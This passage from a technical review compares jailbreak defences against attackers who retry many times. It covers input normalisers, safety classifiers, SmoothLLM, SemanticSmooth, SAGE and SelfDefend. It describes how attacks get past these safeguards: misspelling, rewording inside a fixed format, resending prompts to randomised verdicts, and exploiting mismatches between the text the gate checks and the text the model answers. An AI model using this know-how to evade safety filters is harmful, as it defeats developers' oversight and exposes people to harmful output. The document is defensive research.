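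A developer can also reduce the number of probes by retraining the safety classifier to give different versions of a text the same label, without rewriting the text. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied classifiers that judge a model's answers instead of its prompts, and measured how often at least one paraphrase of an answer changed its label. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, this happened to half of the answers it had confidently labelled unsafe.

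They then trained each classifier to give all the paraphrases of an answer a similar score. The rate of changed labels, averaged over answers that LlamaGuard-3-8B had rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe, fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on a standard test rose slightly. The method should also work on prompts, where it would handle changes of wording that letter-based rules cannot merge. But labels that still change this often would give an attacker many chances to get a reworded prompt past the classifier.

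### One prompt sent a hundred times

If a gate always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a prompt should not improve an attacker's chance of getting past it. Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted that the gate's protection would stay constant as N grew. They measured protection as the ratio of coverage with the defence to coverage without it, so 1 means no protection. The fixed prompts used a structural re-encoding, which presents the request in a format that models handle badly.

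| Attack on the normaliser and WildGuard | Ratio at N = 1 | Ratio at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered copies | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| One fixed prompt, repeated | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The ratio for the fixed prompt rose by 0.08, so the prediction failed. The researchers explain that a retry can help an attacker in two ways. Varying the prompt gets a fresh decision from the gate, and resending a prompt that has already passed gets another answer from the target model. Fixing the prompt rules out only the first. The results for individual requests fit this explanation, since 57 of the 100 broke on some attempts and not on others, while 42 never broke and one broke on nearly every attempt.

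New answers don't fully explain the rising ratio, because they also help an attacker when there is no gate. The ratio probably also rose because the prompts WildGuard admitted were slightly harder for the attacker than average. They drew a harmful answer on 44% of attempts, compared with 48% for all the prompts when only the normaliser was in place. This difference matters on a single attempt, but after 100 attempts 58 of the 60 admitted requests had drawn a harmful answer. Repeated attempts had got past the target model's refusals, while the gate's verdicts had not become more lenient.

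The researchers also ran their plain-request test on Llama-3.1-8B with LlamaGuard-3 in front. This gives a rough idea of what a safety classifier could achieve if a normaliser merged all the copies, leaving the attacker only the plain request to resend.

| What reaches the defence | No gate | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered copies of each request | 89 broken | 16 broken |
| The plain request, 100 times | 52 broken | 5 broken |

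With perfect merging and the gate together, only about five requests could still have succeeded on this model. The gate blocks most plain requests, and merging stops the attacker from searching for a version that the gate misses. The figure comes from one small model and applies only to an attacker who uses nothing but character changes.

### Which text the gate reads

These benefits depend on the gate and the target model reading the same text. A service could easily get this wrong, for example by normalising a copy of the prompt for the gate and sending the original to the model. There are four possible arrangements:

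| Gate reads | Target model reads | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Search for a version that passes the gate and works on the model |
| Normal form | Normal form | Try each surviving form and repeat any that pass |
| Normal form | Original | Once a normal form passes, send every version of it to the model |
| Original | Normal form | Search for a version that passes the gate, which the normaliser then tidies up for the model |

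In the last two rows, the gate checks a different text from the one the model answers. The fourth arrangement is especially risky because an attacker could scramble a request until the gate no longer flagged it, and the normaliser would then restore it to clear English. This arrangement can arise by accident if a later program in the service, unrelated to safety, corrects spelling or converts unusual characters.

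The published comparisons do not show how much each choice matters. When Zhang and colleagues put their normaliser in front of LlamaGuard-3, Best-of-N succeeded on 23 requests against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 16 for LlamaGuard-3 alone. The success rate per attempt rose from 0.23% to 1.60%. But the normaliser changed both the text LlamaGuard-3 screened and the text the model answered, so they do not treat the difference as a measured effect of normalisation.

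Without a gate, the same normaliser raised the success rate per attempt by about a third. With the gate, the rate rose about sevenfold, so the clearer text reaching the model is unlikely to explain the whole increase. LlamaGuard-3 probably also passed more prompts once the random capitals were removed, perhaps because it had treated the capitals as suspicious. An experiment with all four arrangements could settle this.

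A defender who wants to keep such warning signs could screen both the original and the normal form, block the prompt if either fails, and send only the normal form to the model. A request whose normal form failed would stay blocked however the attacker spelled it, and the check on the original could only block additional prompts. The classifier would have to run twice, and people who type badly would trigger more false alarms. Neither of the gates that Zhang and colleagues built works this way.

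Chat systems raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the model often reads much more than the user's latest message. If the gate checks only that message, it misses earlier turns and any retrieved documents. But checking everything can make its verdicts less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents changed the verdicts of prompt classifiers in 3% to 24% of cases, and most of the changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. An attacker who can influence the documents can also use them to probe the gate, and rewriting the user's message will not prevent this.

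Some newer classifiers assess the answer along with the prompt. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) checks the exchange while the target model is writing, and the attack fails if the classifier flags the exchange at any point. This check covers the text that the user will receive. But each new answer to the same prompt gets a new verdict, so an attacker can again probe the classifier by resending a prompt, unless the target model always gives the same answer to that prompt.

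### Defense Against the Dark Prompts

An ordinary chat model can serve as the gate in place of a specially trained classifier. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used one as the evaluator in a system designed specifically against Best-of-N. The system has no normaliser, so the evaluator reads the altered prompt directly. It reasons step by step about whether the prompt asks for something dangerous or looks like an attempt to trick a model, then answers "yes" or "no".

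The system asks the same question several times, 5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator and 25 with the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Each "yes" scores +2 and each "no" scores −1, and a positive total blocks the prompt. Two "yes" votes out of 5, or 9 out of 25, are therefore enough. The researchers tested both evaluators on six sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Blocked with Claude | Blocked with Llama-3-8B |
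|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts published with the original Best-of-N study | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Altered prompts that had broken Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Altered prompts that had failed against Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random altered copies | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Plain harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

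Llama-3-8B recognised 99.8% of the sampled prompts that had jailbroken it, so a model can be good at judging requests that it would have answered. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that altered prompts may even be easier to catch than plain ones, because the alterations look suspicious. The evidence is thin, because the Llama evaluator missed only two of the 159 plain requests, both for slanted political articles, and one of the 1,590 randomly altered copies. If altered prompts are easier to catch, a normaliser in front of the evaluator would remove a useful clue.

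The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The harmless prompts were all spelled normally, so the test did not measure how often the evaluator flags harmless prompts with many typos. The evaluator is instructed to look for trickery, which could make it mistake typos for an attack, and the Granite Guardian results show how badly an oversensitive filter can serve people who make many typos.

The blocking rates of 100% and 99.8% come from replaying prompts that had already succeeded against an undefended model. For the second figure, the researchers made 5,000 altered copies of each of 159 requests and sent all 795,000 to Llama-3-8B without the evaluator. An automatic grader counted 26,946 harmful answers. The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 of the prompts that produced those answers and gave them to the evaluator, which missed two. The test measures how many of these prompts the evaluator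 blocks, but an attacker on the full system would keep searching for one that gets past both the evaluator and the model.

At a miss rate of 0.2%, about 54 of the 26,946 successful prompts would have got past the evaluator (95% confidence interval: about 5 to 194). Those 54 could all have been versions of one request, or they could have come from 54 different requests. The blocking rate would be the same, but coverage of the 159 requests would be under 1% in the first case and 34% in the second. LlamaGuard-3's results against Best-of-N show how far the two measures can diverge.

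Armstrong and colleagues estimate that their evaluator would make Best-of-N about 500 times harder. This assumes the evaluator is equally effective against all altered prompts, but their list of misses suggests it is not. Across the three sets of altered prompts from their replication, the Claude evaluator missed seven prompts, five of which were copies of two requests. An attacker might need far fewer than 500 times as many attempts on the few requests the evaluator tends to miss, and might never succeed on most of the others.

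Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) objects more generally to tests of this kind because attackers who know about a defence will design their attacks around it. Armstrong and colleagues partly answer this objection. They argue that a prompt must be clear enough for the target model to follow but obscure enough for the evaluator to miss, and that these aims conflict.

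An experiment in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which describes a defence with several checks, offers some support. An automated attacker replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms to make them less similar to known jailbreaks. Of these, 232 passed the similarity check, 48 also passed a check on the input, and 20 of those 48 (42%) drew a harmful answer. Of the original prompts, 6.9% passed the input check and 4.9% succeeded, which is about 71% of those that passed. The changes that helped prompts evade the similarity check seem to have made them less effective against the model.

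But a fluent prompt can also pass a gate. Zhang and colleagues got 86 requests past LlamaGuard-3 by paraphrasing them, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 52 of those harmfully. Armstrong and colleagues tested only character changes, so their results don't show how the evaluator would handle a fluent rewording.

The evaluator's votes also involve chance, which is unusual for a gate. If it would answer "yes" to a prompt half the time, that prompt has a 19% chance of passing a round of 5 votes and a 5% chance of passing a round of 25. An attacker can therefore get a new verdict by resending the same text, even after a normaliser has merged every copy.

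## Fixed and randomised defences under repeated attempts

A normaliser always produces the same output for a given text. Some defences instead alter each incoming prompt at random before the target model answers. This can break an attack that depends on exact wording, but it may also give an attacker who resends a prompt a new chance each time.

### Scrambling the prompt and taking a vote

Some jailbreaks append a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request. A method called GCG uses a model's internal calculations to find such a suffix, typically with about 256,000 queries. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly replacing 10% of a suffix's characters cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2, two open-weight models from 2023.

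SmoothLLM turns this brittleness into a defence:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random. The changes fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defence doesn't know where a suffix might be.
2. Have the target model answer every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote and return a random answer from the winning side.

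With more than six copies and enough replaced characters, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee for an idealised suffix that stops working once k or more of its characters change. If α is the chance that a scrambled copy draws a harmless answer, then

chance of stopping one attempt = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t)

where the sum runs over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N. With α = 80%, ten copies stop 99.4% of attempts and twenty stop 99.94%. But if the defence scrambles the prompt afresh each time, an attacker who resends it 100 times still has a 47% chance of at least one success against ten copies, and about 5% against twenty.

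The guarantee does not carry over to Best-of-N, whose misspellings are not finely tuned and resemble SmoothLLM's own random changes. The vote could still help with a request that rarely works. If each scrambled copy had a 10% chance of drawing a harmful answer, six or more out of ten would do so only about 0.015% of the time. But if most copies drew harmful answers, the attacker would win the vote. The vote also needs a judge that recognises harmful answers, and a service with a reliable judge could withhold those answers without a vote.

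The scrambling affects ordinary users too. With twenty copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and each question required twenty answers instead of one.

### Paraphrasing and voting

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but replaces the random characters with rewrites that preserve the meaning. For each copy of the prompt, the defence, SemanticSmooth, picks one of seven transformations, such as correcting the spelling, summarising, paraphrasing or translating into French. A language model applies the transformation, with some randomness in its wording. The target model answers each version, a judge marks each answer as a refusal or not, and the defence returns a random answer from the majority.

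A small trained network chooses the transformations. It tends to choose light ones, such as spelling correction, for ordinary prompts and heavier ones, such as summarising, for prompts that look like attacks. Unlike spelling correction, summarising can remove a fictional story that makes a harmful request seem acceptable.

The table gives results for Vicuna on 50 harmful requests. PAIR and AutoDAN are automated attacks that produce readable prompts. The last column is the share of formatting and content instructions that the model followed on ordinary tasks.

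| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% |
| Vote over several paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| SemanticSmooth with trained choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

Voting over paraphrases did slightly worse than a single paraphrase against the two readable attacks. Most of the gain came from choosing a suitable transformation, which a defence could also do without randomness.

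These attack prompts came from searches against the undefended model. When Ji and colleagues let the attacks search against the defended system, PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests and AutoDAN on 42%, compared with 76% and 90% for the same kind of search without a defence. SemanticSmooth still helped, but less than it had against the replayed prompts.

### How a small leak accumulates

Suppose that a defence stops 99% of attempts and draws a new, independent verdict each time. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that another defence also stops 99% of attempts, but its verdicts never change and its mistakes all concern the same 1% of requests. An attacker who only resends the same prompt gains nothing from persistence:

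| Attempts | New verdict each time | Same verdict each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success at 1% over 100 attempts, the first defence would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 10,000.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this effect the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They studied image classifiers protected by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote among the resulting labels. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. When an attacker resubmitted the same image, the randomised version's accuracy kept falling, even with 100 copies per vote, while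 the fixed version's accuracy stayed level.

Fixing the noise reduced protection only slightly against an attacker who tuned the image to fool the classifier. With about five or more copies per vote, fixed and random noise worked equally well. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection came from combining predictions for nearby images, not from the unpredictability of the noise. SmoothLLM's vote might likewise keep much of its value if SmoothLLM always made the same changes to a prompt, though image results are only indirect evidence for text.

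Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth on language models, using five paraphrases per prompt. They tested it against the Best-of-N character changes and their own fixed-format attack, which re-encodes each request once and sends the resulting prompt 100 times. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it.

| Attack and target model | Per-attempt success | Coverage at N = 100 |
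|---|---|---|
| Fixed format, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% → 32.6% | 95% → 93% |
| Fixed format, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% → 33.1% | 96% → 92% |
| Fixed format, Gemma-2-9B | 51.7% → 2.8% | 97% → 54% |
| Character changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% → 3.7% | 89% → 67% |
| Character changes, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% → 11.4% | 92% → 84% |
| Character changes, Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% → 1.9% | 62% → 41% |

SemanticSmooth cut the fixed format's per-attempt success rate by about a third on Llama and Qwen, but it cut coverage by only two points on Llama and four on Qwen. A test with one attempt per request would have greatly overstated how useful the defence was against a repeat attacker. On Gemma, the per-attempt rate fell so far that 100 attempts no longer made up for it. Coverage also fell more under the character changes, but always by a smaller proportion than the per-attempt rate.

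These figures probably overstate how well SemanticSmooth works. The researchers disclose that its internal judge read the original request, while the paraphraser and target model received the attacker's version. A real service would not have the original. The results also depend on the grader. When WildGuard graded the same answers to the character-changed prompts, it counted 98 to 100 of the 100 requests as broken on every model, probably because it flags answers that merely restate a harmful request.

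### SAGE and SelfDefend

A defence can have a random verdict without altering the user's prompt. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Why Not Act on What You Know?* that models often recognise a jailbreak when asked to classify it but comply when asked to answer it. Llama-3.1-8B identified every harmful request disguised by an attack called DeepInception, yet withstood only 34% of them. Their defence, SAGE, places instructions before the user's prompt that tell the model to check its meaning, look for harmful content hidden inside an innocent task, and then refuse or help. The model judges and answers in one generation. They report that SAGE stopped an average of 99% of attacks across six models, but this figure doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed by retrying the same prompts.

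*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a second model checks the prompt for harmful content while the target model prepares its answer. The service releases the answer only if the check finds nothing wrong. The check rarely delays the answer because the verdict on a harmless prompt is usually one word, "No".

Zhang and colleagues ran SelfDefend's checking model at temperature zero, so its verdict on a given prompt was essentially the same each time. But SAGE's verdict is part of the target model's output, so it can change between attempts when that model runs at temperature 1.

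To measure how much this matters, the researchers used the fixed-format attack and changed only the target model's temperature. The prompt for each request stayed the same, so lowering the temperature to 0 removed nearly all the differences between attempts. The table shows how many of the 100 requests the attack broke within 100 attempts at temperatures 1 and 0.

| Target model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
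|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Coverage fell even without a defence, because the target model's answers had stopped varying, so the researchers subtracted this fall from the results for each defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, coverage fell by 73% of its starting value with SAGE and by 14% with no defence, which gives an adjusted fall of 59 percentage points. The next table gives the adjusted falls, with 95% intervals in brackets.

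| Target model | SAGE | SelfDefend | SAGE minus SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 (44 to 73) | 25 (5 to 44) | 34 (9 to 60) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76 (68 to 85) | −5 (−18 to 18) | 81 (57 to 95) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 (64 to 93) | 8 (−7 to 24) | 74 (49 to 94) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 (3 to 52) | 2 (−24 to 26) | 27 (−7 to 60) |

On the three smaller models, SAGE was much more sensitive to the temperature than SelfDefend, though the temperature also affected SelfDefend on Llama-3.1-8B. On the 70B model, the interval for the difference includes zero, so it is unclear which defence was more sensitive.

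SelfDefend's checking model ran at temperature zero throughout, so its verdicts could hardly have changed. SAGE's adjusted fall is the informative result, at about two to seven times the fall without a defence. The adjustment is imperfect because temperature also affects how readily a model complies, and SAGE's instructions may change that effect.

In LLM Self Defense, the target model also acts as its own judge, but it writes an answer first and then checks it in a separate call. Its adjusted falls were 38, 23 and 8 points on the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the 7–9B range, all smaller than SAGE's. This suggests that the problem lies in combining answering and judging, not simply in using the target model as its own judge. However, LLM Self Defense protected poorly, and at temperature 1 the attack still succeeded on 88, 58 and 97 requests.

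Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate, deterministic check, but their own coverage figures make the choice less clear-cut, because a random verdict does little harm if the chance of a mistake is small enough. Even at temperature 1, SAGE lost fewer requests than SelfDefend on Gemma and Qwen, and at temperature 0 it lost almost none. Against the original Best-of-N character changes at temperature 1, SAGE lost three requests on Llama-3.1-8B, two on the 70B model and none on the other two models.

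SAGE's protection also depends heavily on the target model. Under the fixed-format attack, Gemma and Qwen opened with a refusal on 97% of attempts, but Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 33%. Llama often wrote the requested safety analysis but did not refuse. Requiring an explicit verdict after the analysis made SAGE weaker on all four models. In that experiment, the number of broken requests on Qwen rose from 22 to 86.

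Lowering the temperature partway helped much less than setting it to zero. In a separate run on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded on 67 requests at temperature 1 and 55 at 0.5.

A separate check can block ordinary prompts and delay responses, effects that the temperature experiment did not measure. Wang and colleagues tested their check on 805 ordinary prompts and found that a version using GPT-4 lowered the share that got through by 2.77%. They also trained smaller checking models, which added an average of at most 0.01 seconds to ordinary requests.

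### The same success rate can hide different risks

The share of attempts a defence stops can be misleading, as the results on Gemma show. Under the fixed-format attack at temperature 1, 99.8% of attempts failed with SAGE and 95.6% failed with LlamaGuard-3, a gate that rarely changes its decision on a given prompt. But at least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests with SAGE and on 10 with LlamaGuard-3, a difference too small to rank the two defences.

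LlamaGuard-3 let a few prompts through repeatedly, and its 444 or so failures fell on 10 requests. SAGE failed far less often, and its failures were less concentrated, with about 23 spread over 12 requests. If every attempt had carried the same independent chance of success against a given defence, 100 attempts at each request would have broken about 99 requests with LlamaGuard-3 and 21 with SAGE.

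### When a fixed mistake is worse

A fixed defence tends to fail on the same prompts, which limits a repeat attacker but is also the defence's main weakness. A prompt that gets through once will keep getting through until the developer fixes the flaw. LlamaGuard-3 let through 14 of the 100 fixed-format prompts at least once, and 13 of those drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker could publish such a prompt for others to use with little need for retries.

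Attackers can also test prompts in advance more easily against a fixed defence. LlamaGuard-3's weights are public, so an attacker can run it privately, search for prompts that pass, and send only those to the real service. Secret randomness makes such tests less reliable. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) similarly proposes randomness in both training and using spam filters, because spammers guess which features a filter relies on and then change or remove them. In experiments on spam and network intrusions, this made a standard classifier more robust.

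Randomness can also hinder an attacker who improves a prompt step by step, because if the same prompt sometimes passes and sometimes fails, it takes more attempts to tell whether a change has helped. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this benefit against attackers who see only a system's outputs, and one of their own results shows that fixing the randomness can weaken a defence. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, kept 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise but only 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Fixing the noise in randomised smoothing also invalidates its mathematical guarantee, which assumes fresh random draws.

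The better choice depends partly on how many attempts the attacker can make. Suppose a randomised defence has a 0.2% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, while a fixed one always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest. If an attacker keeps resending one prompt, the randomised defence is safer for up to 52 attempts, and the fixed one is safer beyond that.

Randomness therefore suits services where attempts are scarce or risky, such as one that suspends an account after a few blocked requests. It also helps when an attacker can rehearse against a copy of the defence. A fixed defence is preferable where attackers can retry easily and anonymously, provided the developer looks for holes and repairs them. Repairs are easier with a fixed defence because the developer can reproduce a reported jailbreak and check that the fix works.

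A service could combine some of the advantages of fixed and randomised defences by deriving its random changes from the prompt's normal form and a secret key. Resending a prompt would then produce the same altered copies, but an attacker without the key could not predict them. The answers and the judge would have to be repeatable too, or the verdict could still change. Every misspelling that the normaliser fails to merge would also get its own random changes, giving the attacker another chance.

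## Attackers who vary something else, and how to test for them

A normaliser limits a repeat attacker only if it reduces most of the attacker's prompts to a few normal forms. It can do this to Best-of-N prompts if it is very good at undoing random capitals, shuffled letters and wrong characters. But an attacker who knows or guesses the normaliser's rule can instead change whatever the rule leaves alone, and each such change can produce a new normal form.

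### Changes that a normaliser doesn't merge

The table shows four changes that go beyond spelling, applied to the request "please describe how bread dough rises overnight".

| Change | Harmless example | What a normaliser would have to do to merge it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Why does dough get bigger if I leave it out all night? | Give every phrasing of a question the same wording |
| Translation | Explique comment la pâte à pain lève pendant la nuit | Translate every prompt into one language |
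| Added context | I work in a bakery. Please describe how bread dough rises overnight | Decide which sentences matter and delete the rest |
| Another structure | The same question as one item in a baking quiz | Work out what the prompt is really asking for |

Rules for letters and words can't do any of these four things. A language model could attempt them all, but ordinary users would lose a lot. For example, a defender can't just delete context, because someone who mentions a nut allergy before asking for a recipe needs the answer to take it into account.

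*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives an idea of how much these changes can help an attacker. It allowed 36 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests on six models, from Vicuna to Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating the plain request succeeded on 34% of requests on average. An attack based on translation reached 59%, and the best of several attacks that disguise the request in another structure reached 92.5%. Translation never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, but the structural disguise succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

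### Separating the form of a request from its variation

Rewording gives an attacker many different prompts, while an unusual structure can help even if the prompt never changes. Zhang and colleagues tested which of these advantages defeats which defence. Their fixed-format attack differs from Best-of-N in both respects, because it puts the request in a new form and sends the same prompt every time. To separate the two effects, they added two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. One repeated the plain request, and the other reworded the request 100 times and put each version into the fixed format.

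The table shows how many of 100 requests each attack succeeded on within 100 attempts. SAGE makes the target model check a request and answer it in one response, while LlamaGuard-3 is a separate filter.

| Form of the request | Prompts | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One, repeated | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Misspelt | About 100 different | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Reworded | About 100 different | 69 | not tested | 52 |
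| Fixed format | One, repeated | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Reworded, then fixed format | About 100 different | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE failed because of the format, with losses rising from 7 requests to 67 when the repeated prompt changed from plain text to the fixed format (a rise of 60, 95% interval 49 to 70). Rewording the prompt as well added only 7 more, which could be chance. LlamaGuard-3 failed because of the rewording. Its losses rose from 13 requests to 57 when the attacker reworded the request inside the format (a rise of 44, interval 34 to 54), while adding the format to prompts that already varied made no clear difference.

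These results fit the way the two defences work. Rewording gives the attacker new chances to get past LlamaGuard-3. SAGE depends on the target model recognising a harmful request, and a format the model handles badly can prevent this without any rewording. Resending alone can't explain SAGE's losses, because the attacker also resent the plain request 100 times and broke only 7.

With a perfect normaliser in front of LlamaGuard-3, an attacker who could only misspell words would break no more than about 5 requests, but one who could also reword the requests would probably still break more than 50.

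Zhang and colleagues also put their own, weaker normaliser in front of the undefended model. It left the structure of the request intact, and the fixed format succeeded on 97 requests with it and 95 without it. The normaliser seemed to help a little in front of LlamaGuard-3, where the fixed format succeeded on 6 requests instead of 13, but both numbers are small.

The figure of 67 for SAGE is higher than the 59 in the team's temperature experiment because the earlier runs used a format with a mistake in it. Two repeats with the corrected format gave 61 and 59.

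Most of the answers counted as successes for the 67 requests would have been little use to someone planning harm. The researchers had gpt-5-mini reread every answer it had counted as a success against SAGE and sort it into one of three levels. Of the 469 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 53% were empty outlines or restatements of the task, 35% had some relevant detail, and 12% gave specific, usable instructions. Only 24 of the 67 requests drew at least one answer at the highest level. Counting only such requests reduced the total from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 22 to 6 on Llama-3.3-70B and from 15 to 1 on Gemma-2-9B.

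The share of usable answers was similar with and without SAGE on the three models with enough data to compare. The stricter count therefore lowers the estimate of how dangerous the attack is, but does not change how SAGE compares with no defence.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using both defences because they fail in different ways. The gate stopped most of the fixed-format prompts that got past SAGE, and SAGE did better than the gate against misspelling. The researchers did not test the combination. The reworded fixed format is the obvious threat to it, because that attack succeeded on 74 requests under SAGE and 57 behind the gate.

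### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

SAGE had done well against each part of this attack separately. In the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a single attempt with the fixed format succeeded 4.7% of the time, and 100 attempts with misspelling succeeded on 3% of requests. Repeating the fixed format 100 times succeeded on 67%. A defence can therefore pass separate tests against every attack on a list and still fail when an attacker combines two of them.

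*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) tests defences on a deliberately simple rule, that the model must never write the word "purple". It is always clear whether an answer breaks this rule, so any failure must come from how the defence enforces it.

The researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and trained three small models to avoid it. On ordinary questions from the test set, the trained models avoided the word every time. Suffixes found by GCG made them use it almost every time. The researchers then placed three defences in front of the trained models. One paraphrased the question, one blocked text to which a language model assigns low probability, and one added examples of refusals. The table shows how often the models avoided the word, with the range across the three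 models.

| Defence | Existing GCG suffixes | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Blocking improbable text | 100% | 0–24.2% |
| Examples of refusals | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |

The attacker adapted to both defences with simple changes to the prompt. One change instructed the paraphraser to copy part of the prompt exactly. The other added ordinary sentences at the start, which made the whole prompt look normal to the filter for improbable text.

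These attackers had full access to the model's weights, which a Best-of-N attacker doesn't need, and none of the defences was a fixed rule for letters. But the paraphrasing result is directly relevant to the risk of using a language model as a normaliser, because the model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to rewrite. A spelling rule doesn't have this weakness, although an attacker can evade the rule by spelling correctly.

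Kim and colleagues argue that preprocessing is weak because it does not check the output. A filter that blocks any answer containing "purple" completely solves their problem. Real harm has no such exact definition, so an output filter for a chat service would make mistakes too.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted general search methods to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that add reminders to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Training with circuit breakers failed on all of the HarmBench requests in the test, compared with about half of requests in the original Best-of-N study.

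Four of the 12 defences were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The automated attack, which could see each filter's confidence score, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. In a competition with more than 500 participants, the entrants as a group broke every scenario they attempted. On a selected subset, the entrants succeeded in every case, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%.

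Nasr and colleagues' criticism of fixed test sets also applies to input sanitisation. A defender who tests a spelling corrector only on stored Best-of-N prompts learns how well it handles an attack that an informed attacker would no longer use. The attack success rates they report don't carry over, because they did not test a normaliser and many of the defences they did test were meant to stop prompt injection.

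### When a defence raises the attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues partly accept, for filters, the argument that an imperfect defence is still useful if it makes attacks slower or more expensive. They call filters limited but useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. But they deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and they don't regard a defence as secure if someone can break it by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day.

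*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports more optimistic results from tests that gave every attack in a group the same number of prompts. Its most protective combination, with checks before and after the target model and a change to the prompt in between, cut attack success by an average of 97.4% on two older models. It also lowered a measure of answer quality by 9.2% and added about two seconds per answer. A lighter combination cut attack success by 94.6% and added about half a second. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, these combinations cut attack success by between 92% and 100%, but they also rejected 7% to 8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The tests used attacks chosen for their success on undefended models, and the paper acknowledges that it may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences.

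Attackers on a real service risk having their accounts suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, avoided commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often led to suspensions. Defences can also make an attack take more work to find. In the purple experiment, GCG needed about 100 steps to find a working suffix for one undefended model, more than 500 after the first round of training and 2,300 after training on earlier suffixes. But once someone has found a suffix or format that works on many requests, other people can reuse it with little effort.

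To show that a normaliser makes a model harder to jailbreak, a defender would have to compare the most efficient working attack before installation with the most efficient one afterwards. On undefended Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues needed a median of 12.6 attempts for a first success with misspelling, but only 1.8 with the fixed format. A normaliser that completely blocked misspelling would therefore push an informed attacker towards a method that needs fewer attempts. It would hinder only people who don't know of an alternative or can't use one.

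The number of attempts to a first success can itself mislead. The next table shows it for the fixed format on the same model:

| Defence | Requests broken, out of 100 | Median attempts to a first success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1.8 |
| SAGE | 67 | 20.2 |
| Normaliser and WildGuard | 58 | 2.5 |
| Normaliser and LlamaGuard-3 | 6 | 2.8 |

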